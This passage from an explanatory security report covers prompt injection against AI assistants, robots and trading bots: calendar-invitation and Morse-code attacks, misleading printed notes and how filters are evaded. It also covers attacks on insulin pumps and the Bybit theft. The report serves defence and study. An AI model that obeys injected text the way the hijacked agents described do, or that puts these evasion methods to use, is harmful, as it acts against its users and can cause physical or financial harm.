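That was probably too optimistic. On 17 August 2025 one of the three, Or Yair, reported another successful attack to Google, according to Rambler's *Gemini на Android можно было обмануть через обычное уведомление*. He had put the instructions in an ordinary phone notification, such as one from WhatsApp or Slack. The first paper had warned that assistants with access to notifications might be vulnerable. Mondo's *Noćna mora na Androidu* reports that the new attack could again open windows, start a boiler and change the temperature,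 but that there is no evidence of criminals using it. Google has since fixed the problem, and Rambler reports that users don't need to install an update.

### Why the attack needs no bug

Every conventional program in the calendar attack worked as designed. The calendar stored the title, the agent fetched it, and Google Home carried out a command from an assistant that had permission to give it. The weakness is in how a language model processes text. The developer's rules, the user's request and the invitation's title all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next one. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the explanation from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

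Databases once had a similar problem. Many websites built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type part of a command into the box for a name and the database would run it. Security engineers call this SQL injection, after SQL, the language used for the commands. The fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never runs the text as a command.

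Nobody has found an equivalent for the inside of a language model. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, trace both SQL injection and prompt injection to the mixing of instructions with data, but consider prompt injection more dangerous. SQL injection usually affects only a database, while a hijacked assistant can do anything its permissions allow.

Developers can mark which text comes from the user and train the model to give that text priority. This makes attacks less reliable. But an attacker can imitate the markers, and the model has only learned from examples to favor the user's text, with no program enforcing the rule. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, Schneier (2025) wrote of the Gemini experiment that the weakness is "a fundamental property of current LLM technology" and that solving it will take new science.

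### Robots that read signs

A robot that plans its movements with a vision-language model can take instructions from any writing in view. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked three models to plan what a robot arm should do. The correct plan was to put a piece of fruit in the blue basket. A printed note on the table carried one of 20 misleading messages or, for comparison, "Have a nice day!" Each model made 1,890 plans, ten for every combination of the 21 notes, three table arrangements and three wordings of the command. The experiment tested only the planning, and no arm moved.

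The misleading notes worked in 27 percent of trials with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 29.4 percent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 percent with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The friendly note never changed the result, and notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written as if they came from the system, an operator or a safety procedure worked in 57 to 80 percent of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command.

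A more detailed command made the robot easier to mislead. Notes that rewrote the sorting rule worked in 20 percent of trials with GPT-4o and 38 percent with Gemini when the command spelled out the full rule, but they never worked when the command stated no rule.

In 99.9 percent of the successful attacks, the explanation that came with the plan mentioned the note, so the model had read it correctly and treated it as an order. Because Qwen's explanations seldom mentioned the notes, its low attack success rate probably doesn't mean it was better at deciding which instructions to follow. The researchers warn that a more noticeable sign might work on it.

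All three models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may resist such notes better. But printed text can also mislead AI systems outside photographs of a tidy table. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), it misled a small ground vehicle with a camera in over 80 percent of attempts, even when distance, lighting and motion blur varied. The researchers chose the wording in advance, without access to the vehicle's model or the user's request.

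Samarakoon and colleagues also tried three simple defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the picture prevented 75 to 100 percent of the attacks that had succeeded without a defence, depending on the model. Having the same model check the plan in a separate step prevented 85 to 100 percent. Covering all the text before the model saw the picture prevented all of them. They did not test these defences against attackers who changed their notes in response, though rewording a note would not help an attacker if the model could not see the text.

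But a robot that fetches medicines has to read labels, and some signs are real warnings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm whose model ignored a handwritten warning of wet paint and went ahead and boxed a toy. In another test, the same model refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained words telling it to stop. A useful robot has to follow some signs and ignore others, and it often can't tell which from the wording alone.

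### Robots that share a model

A false notice can also affect a robot that never observes it. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) simulated a kitchen in which a single language model, GPT-4o-mini, chose the actions of two or three robots that had to put food in the fridge. The researchers added a notice to the first robot's observations, falsely claiming that a mug and an egg were contaminated and had to be broken. In all five runs with two robots, the second robot carried out at least part of this instruction, although the notice was not in its own observations. It did so in three of five runs when the researchers repeated the test.

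A notice that only the second robot saw never affected the first. The paper attributes this to the model having already chosen the first robot's action by the time it comes to the notice. But the model received both robots' observations before choosing any action, so this explanation is hard to reconcile with the design. The model may have tended to give the extra job to whichever robot came later in the list. When both robots saw the notice, the second still did most of the breaking.

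Sending the model a separate request for each robot stopped the spread in all five runs. But the robots still shared a record of what each had observed, and the researchers found a notice that could spread through that record. The notice presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food the second robot was carrying. In one of five runs, that robot finished its own task and then broke the egg.

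An owner who checked only the fridge might not notice such an attack. In 13 of 30 runs with the false notice, the robots put all the food in the fridge but also broke what the notice told them to break.

### Filters and trained resistance

Many developers put a filter in front of the assistant, usually a small model that looks for malicious instructions. They may also train the assistant on examples of attacks. Both methods do well in tests against a fixed list of known attacks, but real attackers can keep changing their wording until an attack works.

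Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences in this way. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers. In the automated attacks, a program proposed a wording, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. More than 500 people also competed to find attacks by hand. Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time, although the failure rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. One model trained to resist hidden instructions had let through 2 percent of a standard set of attacks, but failed against 96 percent of the adaptive ones. Four of the defences were filters, of which three failed more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth failed 71 percent of the time.

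Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have no commercial reason to exaggerate the weakness of language models. The tests did favour the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and could see how suspicious each filter rated their text. Someone who sends an invitation to a stranger gets no such feedback, but can open an account with the same assistant and test the attack there, much as Nassi and colleagues used their own accounts.

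An attacker can also get past a small filter by disguising an instruction as a puzzle that the assistant can solve but the filter cannot, as Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains. A filter as powerful as the assistant would catch more of these disguised instructions, but it would make every request slower and more expensive.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. But even a very good filter has limited value against attackers who write to many people, because sending another invitation takes almost no effort. If a filter stopped 99 percent of malicious invitations, an attacker who sent 10,000 would still get 100 through. Brodt and colleagues therefore argue for further defences at each later stage of an attack, for example against hidden text that the assistant saves to its memory or that spreads from one agent to another.

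Making the model more cautious isn't necessarily the answer, because a home assistant also has to act when it should. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 17 filmed household scenes. In some, speech from a television sounded like a command, and in another a yoga pose resembled a fall. Only three scenes called for action, two with genuine commands and one with a real fall. Every AI set-up missed the fall, and all but one also missed both commands. A program that never did anything would have been right in 14 of the 17 scenes, or 82 percent. Three scenes are too few for a reliable rate, but they show how an assistant can score well on security and still fail to act in an emergency.

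### Deciding the steps before reading the invitation

Hidden text will sometimes fool a model, so another approach limits what the fooled model can do. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed one such design, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains how CaMeL works. One model, the planner, reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second model reads emails, invitations and other untrusted text and extracts the information the program needs, but it cannot use any tools or give instructions to the planner. Ordinary software runs the program, labels each piece of information with its source and who may read it, and checks those labels against a set of rules before every action.

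In the calendar attack, the user asks for the week's events. The planner writes a program that fetches the events, has the second model summarise them and displays the summary. None of these steps involves Google Home. The malicious title may well mislead the second model, and the user could get a false or offensive summary, but the second model cannot open a window.

When the user says "thanks", the planner treats it as a new request. If the planner also receives the earlier conversation, including the summary, the attacker's text can reach it. According to Brodt and colleagues, attackers use delayed triggers to get around assistants that fix their plan before reading untrusted text. The software therefore has to keep that text from the planner in later requests too, perhaps by replacing the summary with a placeholder. The planner then receives only "thanks", which requires no action, so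 the windows stay shut.

The labels matter when the user's request involves a device. Suppose the user asks Gemini to switch on the boiler an hour before the first meeting tomorrow. The program contains a command to the boiler, and the time comes from the calendar. An attacker cannot add a command to open the windows, but could send an invitation to a 3 a.m. meeting so that the boiler comes on at 2. Because the time is labeled as coming from a stranger's invitation, a rule can block the command or require the user's approval.

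Limiting an assistant's permissions alone would not give this protection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an assistant allowed to send email can also send private data in a plausible-looking message. A rule based on the data's source can block that message and allow others. According to the same paper, the planner's programs, written in a restricted form of Python, are hard to check thoroughly in advance, so the guarantees are weaker than they could be.

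The main drawback of such a design is that the assistant can no longer do some things people want. It cannot carry out a request such as "do what the plumber's email says about the boiler", because the steps are in the email. It also has difficulty with any job where the next step depends on what it has just read. In a home this may be a modest loss, since few people want an invitation to control which devices switch on.

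The loss is greater for a robot because most of its work depends on what it finds in the room. Even with a fixed plan, the robot needs the second model to locate the fruit, and a misleading sign could still cause that model to give the wrong location. The robot would then follow its plan correctly but make the wrong movement, much as a grid controller does when it receives forged measurements.

### Asking the user first

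Google's requirement for approval can stop the windows from opening only if the user understands the request. Few people would knowingly agree to open them after asking about their meetings. In Yair's second attack, Gemini showed the real request on the screen in a foreign language, or hid it in a link, while it asked something harmless aloud. When the user said "yes" to the harmless question, the system treated the answer as permission for the hidden action. A driver who was not looking at the screen would have had little chance of noticing.

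This failure happened because the model presented the question, so ordinary software should present it instead. The software has the command it is about to send, so it could display "Open the bedroom window?" in fixed words and accept only a tap on that message. An attacker's text could not then change the question, but users would lose some of the convenience of voice control.

People also stop reading confirmation prompts that they see too often. Nassi and colleagues suggest asking only when the assistant acts after reading outside material, which would leave most everyday commands uninterrupted. They also suggest a countdown with a cancel button and an easy way to undo an action. But they left the countdown out of their estimate of the remaining risk because it relies on the user noticing the danger. None of these measures would suit a robot that makes a new movement every few seconds.

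### Whether anyone can remove the problem completely

The NCSC wrote on 8 December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as SQL injection, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. The agency's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes language models as "inherently confusable" and prompt injection as a risk that no product can fully remove. Designers should therefore consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool connected to the model.

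The agency compares the model to a "confused deputy", the traditional term for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. According to The Record, the agency believes the usual fixes for this don't work with language models. The agency also mentions a proposed solution that its author admitted would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

The best reply is that a system can be secure even if the model inside it is not. Parameterised queries protect a database by keeping untrusted text separate from commands, so the database doesn't have to detect malicious text. CaMeL does much the same for an assistant's actions. If the planner never receives the invitation, an attacker gains nothing by rewording its title.

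This reply is convincing for the calendar attack, but less so for jobs where outside text has to influence what the machine does. In those jobs, a rule or a person must still decide which text to trust, and either can be wrong. The NCSC recommends managing the risk through careful design, so it does not necessarily disagree about CaMeL. It remains uncertain whether companies will accept the restrictions, since they sell assistants largely on the promise that people can hand over jobs without planning the steps.

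Until they do, this kind of attack will suit people who could never break into a power plant. A burglar or a stalker needs only a laptop and an email address. A state gains little from controlling a single boiler, but it could send the same invitation to many homes. Nassi and colleagues also warn of attacks that could affect anyone who comes across them, such as a false restaurant listing on Google Maps with instructions hidden in its name.

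Owners can partly protect themselves by disconnecting windows, door locks and other sensitive devices from any assistant that reads messages from strangers. If they leave only the lights connected, an attacker can do little more than annoy them. A boiler is safer to leave connected if it has its own temperature limit that the assistant cannot change.

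## Insulin pumps run by an algorithm

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, a hormone that lowers blood glucose, because their bodies make little or none. Too little insulin lets glucose climb and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much can cause a seizure, coma or death. *GlucOS* (2024), a paper on secure insulin delivery, points out that nobody can remove insulin from the body once a pump has delivered it. This makes an attack on a pump harder to undo than one that switches on a boiler, which the owner can switch off again.

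### How automated insulin delivery works

An automated insulin system is a control loop worn on the body. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and sends the reading by radio to software on a pump or phone. The software predicts glucose levels, usually 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and adjusts the pump about every five minutes, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, a 2026 review. Users of nearly all systems still have to enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

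Most commercial systems calculate doses with equations that engineers wrote, not with machine learning. Tandem's Control-IQ, for example, uses a mathematical model of the user's glucose, according to UVA Health's *UVA-Developed Artificial Pancreas Effective for Children Ages 6-13, Study Finds*. Some products do learn from their users. The iLet starts with only the user's weight and adjusts to their insulin needs over time, as JDRF's *FDA Clears a New Artificial Pancreas System* explains. Diabeloop calls its algorithms "self-learning", and MiniMed (2026) calls its own "adaptive". These words could describe anything from a neural network to a program that updates a few settings, and neither company specifies which in its announcement.

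Researchers at the University of Virginia tested a neural network that sets insulin doses. Fifteen adults spent 20 hours with it and 20 hours with an advanced conventional system. Their glucose was in the target range 86 percent of the time with the network and 87 percent with the conventional system, according to UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*. The network needed a sixth of the computing power, which matters in a device as small as a pump, but the researchers said it was not ready for patients. Machine learning is already used to recommend insulin doses, for example in the program d-Nav.

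### Pumps that obeyed strangers

Many pumps accept commands by radio so that users can give themselves insulin without reaching under their clothes. Older pumps often had no good way to tell the owner's remote control from someone else's transmitter. *Hijacking an insulin pump* (Li, Raghunathan and Jha, 2011) described attacks that exploit this weakness. In 2016 Johnson & Johnson warned more than 100,000 patients that an attacker could make their pumps deliver an overdose, according to Black Duck's *The IoT Within Us*.

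The best-known case is the recall of Medtronic's MiniMed 508 and Paradigm pumps. On 27 June 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* that someone nearby could connect to a pump and change its settings. About 4,000 American patients may have been affected, according to ACP's *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019). Medtronic could not update the pumps, so it offered patients other models. The FDA's recall database gives the cause as "device design". The pumps may have had no bug, because they were built to accept commands by radio.

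Replacing these pumps took years. In October 2021 Medtronic widened a related recall of remote controls to include everyone who had bought a remote and who it thought might still have one of the pumps, according to FDA's *Medtronic Recalls Remote Controllers Used with Paradigm and 508 MiniMed Insulin Pumps*. Medtronic wrote to pump users again in January 2023 (*URGENT*, 2023). Newer pumps have had problems too, and in 2022 CISA published an advisory on Medtronic's 600 series.

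Some patients wanted the old pumps because of the weakness. Before companies sold systems that adjusted insulin automatically, people with diabetes wrote their own software to do it, including an open-source program called OpenAPS. OpenAPS needed a pump that accepted commands from a home-made controller, and certain old Medtronic models did. People bought them second-hand, sometimes long after the warranty had ended.

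Patients who used the insecure radio link to run OpenAPS had good medical reasons. In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026) set up OpenAPS to match its results in real adults, who had spent about 76 percent of the time in the target glucose range, above the recommended minimum of 70 percent. For these patients, the radio link was both a danger and the only way to get a treatment that worked. A manufacturer could have given them the same benefit safely by letting owners authorise their own controllers with a cryptographic key. The pump would still have rejected commands from anyone else, though the manufacturer might worry about its liability for software it had never tested.

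### A correct calculation from a false reading

Securing the pump's radio does not protect the patient if an attacker can falsify the glucose reading. The numbers in the following example are invented, real systems use more complicated calculations, and nobody should use the example to choose a dose.

Suppose the software aims for a glucose level of 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40. The software calculates

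dose = (reading − 120) / 40 − insulin still active from earlier doses

The patient's true glucose level is 120 mg/dL, so the correct dose is zero. An attacker changes the reading to 200. The software follows its formula exactly and calculates (200 − 120) / 40 = 2 units, which the pump delivers. If the patient doesn't eat, those two units lower glucose by about 80, to 40 mg/dL. Low glucose begins at about 70, and 40 is an emergency.

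A maximum dose helps only if it limits the right quantity.

| Reading | Limit | Insulin delivered | Glucose after it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, true | None | 0 units | 120 |
| 200, false | None | 2 units | 40 |
| 200, false | 1 unit per dose | 1 unit, then 1 more five minutes later | 40 |
| 200, false | 1 unit active at a time | 1 unit | 80 |
| 200, true | 1 unit active at a time | 1 unit | 160 |

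A limit on each dose delays the overdose by only five minutes, because the software then wrongly calculates that the patient still needs another unit. A limit on the total active insulin keeps the patient's blood glucose at 80, and it works just as well if the attacker sends a reading of 400. But it also slows treatment when a reading of 200 is true. And if the attacker keeps sending false readings for hours, the pump will deliver more insulin as the first unit wears off.

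A low-glucose alarm set at 70 would not sound in this example if it used the same falsified reading of 200. An alarm with its own sensor would sound when the patient's glucose fell to 70, much as independent monitoring saved the plasma at the French blood service. The patient could then eat sugar, provided the alarm woke them. Few people wear two sensors, but a finger-prick test gives a separate reading to anyone who feels unwell or doubts the screen. Falsifying the glucose reading is a form of false data injection, the attack described earlier for power grids, but a grid operator can compare hundreds of meters, while a pump usually has only one sensor.

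### Two experiments with falsified glucose

*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a neural network that predicts glucose. The study used eight weeks of recorded data from each of six people with type 1 diabetes. The imagined attacker could change the sensor readings but could only view the meal and insulin records, and did not know how the network worked. A program searched for false readings that would make the network predict high glucose, which would lead a dosing app to recommend more insulin.

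The attack's success rate varied widely between patients. When true glucose was normal, the attack produced a false prediction of high glucose in 67.4 percent of cases during fasting and 44.2 percent after meals for the most resistant patient. For the most vulnerable patient, the rates were 100 percent during fasting and 97.9 percent after meals. When true glucose was already low, the most dangerous time to add insulin, success rates ranged from 28 to 100 percent.

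These percentages don't measure how often a patient would be harmed. For a fasting patient, the researchers counted any prediction above 125 mg/dL as high. In the example above, a prediction of 130 would lead to a dose of a quarter of a unit, which is unlikely to hurt anyone. The researchers also required the false readings to be in the high range. A network that predicts high glucose from high readings is working as it should, so the experiment is stronger evidence of the danger of trusting a sensor than of a flaw specific to machine learning. The researchers assumed, based on known weaknesses, that an attacker could intercept the Bluetooth connection, but did not intercept it themselves.

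Bird and colleagues tampered with a real commercial glucose sensor. They placed it in a small chamber, which pumps filled with a sugar solution that matched a simulated patient's glucose minute by minute. OpenAPS, which uses fixed equations, read the sensor and set the simulated patient's insulin. The researchers then used a phone app to overwrite the sensor's stored readings with higher ones.

In three runs without an attack, the readings differed from the true level by 3.6 percent on average. In three runs under attack, the difference was 18.8 percent, and OpenAPS recommended more insulin. The sensor normally shuts down if its readings change suspiciously fast, but the attack didn't trigger a shutdown. Bird and colleagues cite an average error below 20 percent as a standard for acceptable performance, so the sensor would have passed a check on average accuracy alone while it was under attack.

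The paper shows that falsified readings from real hardware can reach the dosing software and change the dose. It doesn't establish that this attack would have caused dangerously low blood sugar, because the patient was simulated and the paper doesn't give the amount of extra insulin. The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

An attacker might even mislead the software with true readings. The *GlucOS* paper describes someone at a restaurant who serves a person with diabetes carefully chosen amounts of carbohydrate, so that the person's glucose follows a pattern that makes a machine-learning model recommend a harmful dose. Encryption would not prevent this, since nobody has altered any data. However, the attack would take a lot of work, and limits on active insulin would still apply.

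### Detectors and false alarms

Software can look for readings that don't fit a patient's usual pattern. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) tested three such detectors on data from 12 people. A detector trained on everyone's data missed more false readings from a patient whose glucose was often abnormal, because a false high looked like one of that patient's ordinary highs. People whose diabetes is hardest to control may therefore get the least protection.

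Training only on data from the three patients who were hardest to attack helped one detector catch 27.5 percent more false readings and another catch 16.8 percent more. The third caught every false reading either way. However, the researchers used only one attack program, and a real attacker could adjust the readings until the detector accepted them.

They also considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm. This is reasonable if an alarm only prompts the patient to check, but less so if the system then stops the insulin.

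### Why a pump can't simply lock or switch off

A fault in the Tandem Mobi pump can stop insulin delivery even when nothing is blocking the flow. The company had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault as of 28 October 2026, according to *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (Ticong, 2026). No attacker was involved, but a security feature that shut down the pump whenever it detected something unusual could also interrupt insulin delivery and cause similar harm.

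A better response to a suspicious reading is usually to stop the automatic adjustments, return to the patient's preset background dose and ask for a finger-prick test. This limits both an overdose and a long interruption in insulin delivery. It isn't always safe, because a patient whose glucose is already falling may need the pump to stop for a while.

Strict access controls can also interfere with treatment. An emergency doctor may have to change a device's settings when the patient is unconscious and can't supply a password. This problem is serious for a pacemaker, which is inside the body, but less so for an insulin pump, because the doctor can disconnect the pump and give insulin or sugar another way. Designers can also let a new controller connect only when someone holds it against the device, which would stop an attacker across the street but not one at the bedside.

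Encryption and identity checks also use power. A pump's owner can recharge it or change its battery, so battery life is a poor reason to leave its commands unprotected. Battery life matters more for a tiny disposable sensor, and most for an implant whose battery a surgeon has to replace. Even a device that rejects every false command uses energy to receive and check each one, so an attacker could try to drain its battery with repeated requests.

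Disconnecting a device avoids some of these risks but loses the benefits of the connection. Former US vice president Dick Cheney revealed in 2013 that the wireless function of his heart implant had been switched off for fear of assassination, as Elnawawy and colleagues recount in their 2024 paper. That made sense for someone with powerful enemies and doctors close at hand. But most people with diabetes are in far more danger from the disease than from assassination, and an automated insulin system cannot work without a connection to its sensor.

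### What US law requires

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. It applies to what the law calls "cyber devices", according to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025). These are, broadly, medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that wants permission to sell one must:

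- give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them;
- have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and provide updates, with urgent ones for critical flaws;
- supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones.

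The duty to provide updates addresses the main problem with the recalled Medtronic pumps. The list of components lets a company check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects its product. Neither would necessarily stop a false glucose reading. The FDA might help prevent one if it uses the words "related systems" to make companies examine the sensors and phones that their software depends on. The 2024 paper found that companies rarely did so. It looked at 20 devices with machine learning and judged that over 80 percent of their makers had described no security assessment or an inadequate one. Those devices reached the market before the new law could have had much effect, and the researchers relied largely on public summaries, which may leave out some of the companies' work.

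The FDA's current advice on meeting these requirements is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which gives recommendations on design, labelling and the documents that companies should submit. It was issued in February and replaced a version from June 2025. The revision changed little of substance and mainly updated references to the FDA's new rules on quality management, according to *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

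The law does most for new products, but many older devices stay in use, including in hospitals. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Healthcare Organizations Report Medical Device Cyber-Attacks* reports that 44 percent of organisations in a 2026 survey said they used devices with known, unpatched flaws. RunSafe, a company that sells security products, surveyed 551 healthcare professionals.

### Whether an attack has harmed a patient

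No attacker is publicly confirmed to have harmed someone through an insulin pump or glucose sensor. The FDA knew of no confirmed harm from the weakness when it announced the Medtronic recall in 2019, according to AACE's *FDA issues warning* (2019). Elnawawy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had reported a real attack on the kind of system they studied.

This record is some evidence that such attacks are rare, because insecure pumps were in use for years and researchers had publicly explained the danger. An attacker usually had to be close enough to send the pump radio commands, and someone that close often has simpler ways to hurt its owner. An attacker could also harm only one person at a time and had no obvious way to make money from it.

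But the record can't rule out undetected attacks. Low glucose is a common complication of insulin treatment, and a doctor who sees it will first suspect a missed meal or a miscounted dose. If the attacker falsified the readings, the pump's records would show an appropriate response to high glucose. To discover the attack, someone would have to compare those records with an independent blood test and investigate why they disagreed. A hospital has even less reason to suspect sabotage than the owners of the smaller Polish heating plant, who first blamed a contractor for their shutdown.

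False readings have harmed patients even without an attacker. Bird and colleagues describe a recall of glucose sensors from one Abbott production line that gave falsely low readings. Patients' glucose stayed too high for days without their knowing, and the company linked the fault to 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths. An attacker who could falsify readings on the same scale might do similar harm.

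Changes in the technology could make that easier. MiniMed's newest pump has no screen, and its owner controls it from a phone, which also delivers its software updates. This lets the company repair a flaw quickly, which Medtronic couldn't do with the pumps it recalled in 2019. But an attacker who took over the phone app or the update service wouldn't have to be near each patient. That access would be much more useful to a hostile state than a radio connection that only reaches across a room.

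## Thefts from financial software that worked as written

It is hard to make money by hijacking an insulin pump, but hijacking software that moves money is an obvious way to profit. Much like software that operates valves or motors, financial software checks that an order has valid authorisation and then carries it out. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, by obtaining valid authorisation for an order that nobody at the company meant to give. People, not an AI, approved that order. In May 2026 someone exploited a similar weakness to take money from a wallet belonging to an AI chatbot.

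### How attackers reached Bybit's signers

Bybit kept a large amount of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a cold wallet, whose secret keys stay offline. A blockchain is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. The wallet was a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds funds and releases them according to rules in its code. According to Curvegrid (2025), the wallet required digital signatures from three of six authorised people. The signers prepared each transaction on a web page run by a supplier, Safe, and signed it on a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the secret key.

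The attackers started with the supplier, Safe. On 4 February, according to Elastic's *Bit ByBit*, a Safe developer ran a stock-trading program that contained hidden malware, probably after being tricked into downloading it. Safe's cloud account required a second proof of identity at login, then issued a temporary token so that users didn't have to repeat the check for every action. The attackers bypassed the check by taking over the developer's tokens, according to a Safe statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). They spent nearly two weeks studying Safe's systems and had altered the web page by 19 February.

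The script the attackers added acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet or from one other address, which was probably their own, so Safe's other customers had no reason to notice it. The attackers put the clean files back two minutes after the theft, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Safe said its source code was never compromised, which is consistent with the theft. The attackers changed the copy that the web server sent to browsers, so a review of the source code would have found nothing wrong.

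Sygnia, a forensic company working for Bybit, found no break-in at Bybit itself. That conclusion favored Bybit, but Safe, which would have benefited from the opposite conclusion, also traced the attack to the computer of one of its own developers.

### Approving one transaction and signing another

On 21 February Bybit's staff began a routine transfer out of the cold wallet. When a signer approved it, the script saved the transfer's details, sent a different transaction to the hardware wallet for signing, and then restored the original details alongside the new signature. Rivas, Santos and Sanz infer in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025) that the web page showed every signer the transfer they expected.

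The hardware wallets received the substituted transaction, so they could have exposed it. But some models can't display such a transaction in readable form, and others show a list of technical fields. A signer would have had to notice that a field called "operation" contained 1 instead of 0. A 1 in that field was not a clear warning, because a legitimate Bybit transaction in January had also contained it. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, admitted that he had not fully checked the transaction on his device, according to Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster*.

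The 1 made the contract run another program with access to the wallet's own settings. That program looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it overwrote the setting that determines which program governs the wallet, so that the attackers' program governed it instead. The contract checked the three signatures, found them valid and executed the transaction. After that, the attackers needed no more signatures, and they emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, or less than three minutes on Ethereum.

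Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) concludes that neither a flaw in the contract nor a coding error caused the theft. This seems right about the contract, but a coding error in Safe's server may have contributed. The server apparently accepted the original details with a signature that didn't match them, and Rivas and colleagues found that Safe added a check for this afterwards. The check might have stopped this version of the attack, but attackers who controlled the page could have changed what it displayed in some other way.

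Five days after the theft, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor. The notice gives no evidence, but an independent investigator known as ZachXBT linked the movements of the stolen money to North Korean hackers, and so did Safe's inquiry with the security company Mandiant. North Korea is unusual among hostile states in stealing on this scale for money. Elastic puts North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts since 2017 at more than $6 billion.

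### A chatbot with a wallet

Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, answers public posts on the social network X. Bankr trades cryptocurrency on plain-language orders, including X posts addressed to its bot, Bankrbot. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes a post in which Bankr explained that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet.

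In May 2026 an attacker posted a message in Morse code that ordered Bankrbot to send the attacker three billion DRB tokens. Grok published the decoded text in its reply, and Bankrbot carried out the order. Estimates of the tokens' value range from $150,000 to $200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

A membership token in Grok's wallet had unlocked wider transfer rights. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent the token as a gift, but The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* reports that it was already in the wallet. If it was a gift, Bankr let a stranger increase an account's permissions without the owner's consent, which would be a serious design fault even without an AI.

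Nobody stole a password or key. The attacker used prompt injection on Grok, as the researchers did with Gemini. Decoding Morse code is harmless in itself, so the theft also depended on Bankrbot, which treated any order from Grok's genuine account as if the wallet's owner had given it. Bankr had once blocked orders in Grok's replies for this reason, but did not carry the block over to the latest version of its bot. It added a new block after the theft. Its developer said 80 percent of the money had been returned.

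About two weeks later, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets, and the cause is disputed. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that the founder of the security company SlowMist suspected someone had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. One victim's account suggested that the attacker had obtained the private keys, in which case ignoring Grok's posts would not have helped.

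An attacker can also misuse an agent without fooling its model. In March 2025 aixbt, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000. According to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, someone affiliated with the project said an intruder had entered its control dashboard and queued two replies that triggered the payments. The agent posted that someone had "baited" it. The human account is more credible, though it also reflects better on the people who built the model, because a model often can't tell how an instruction reached it and aixbt also got the amount wrong.

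Commands can also change on their way from the model to the wallet. Many developers connect agents to models through routers, which are services that pass messages between them. Frances reports in *Researchers Warn Malicious AI Agent Routers Can Steal Crypto* that University of California researchers tested 428 routers and found nine that inserted malicious code into the agent's commands. One router took ether from a researcher's wallet. Like Safe's altered web page, such a router can turn a legitimate order into a different one that still has valid authority.

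### A screen that shows the real transaction

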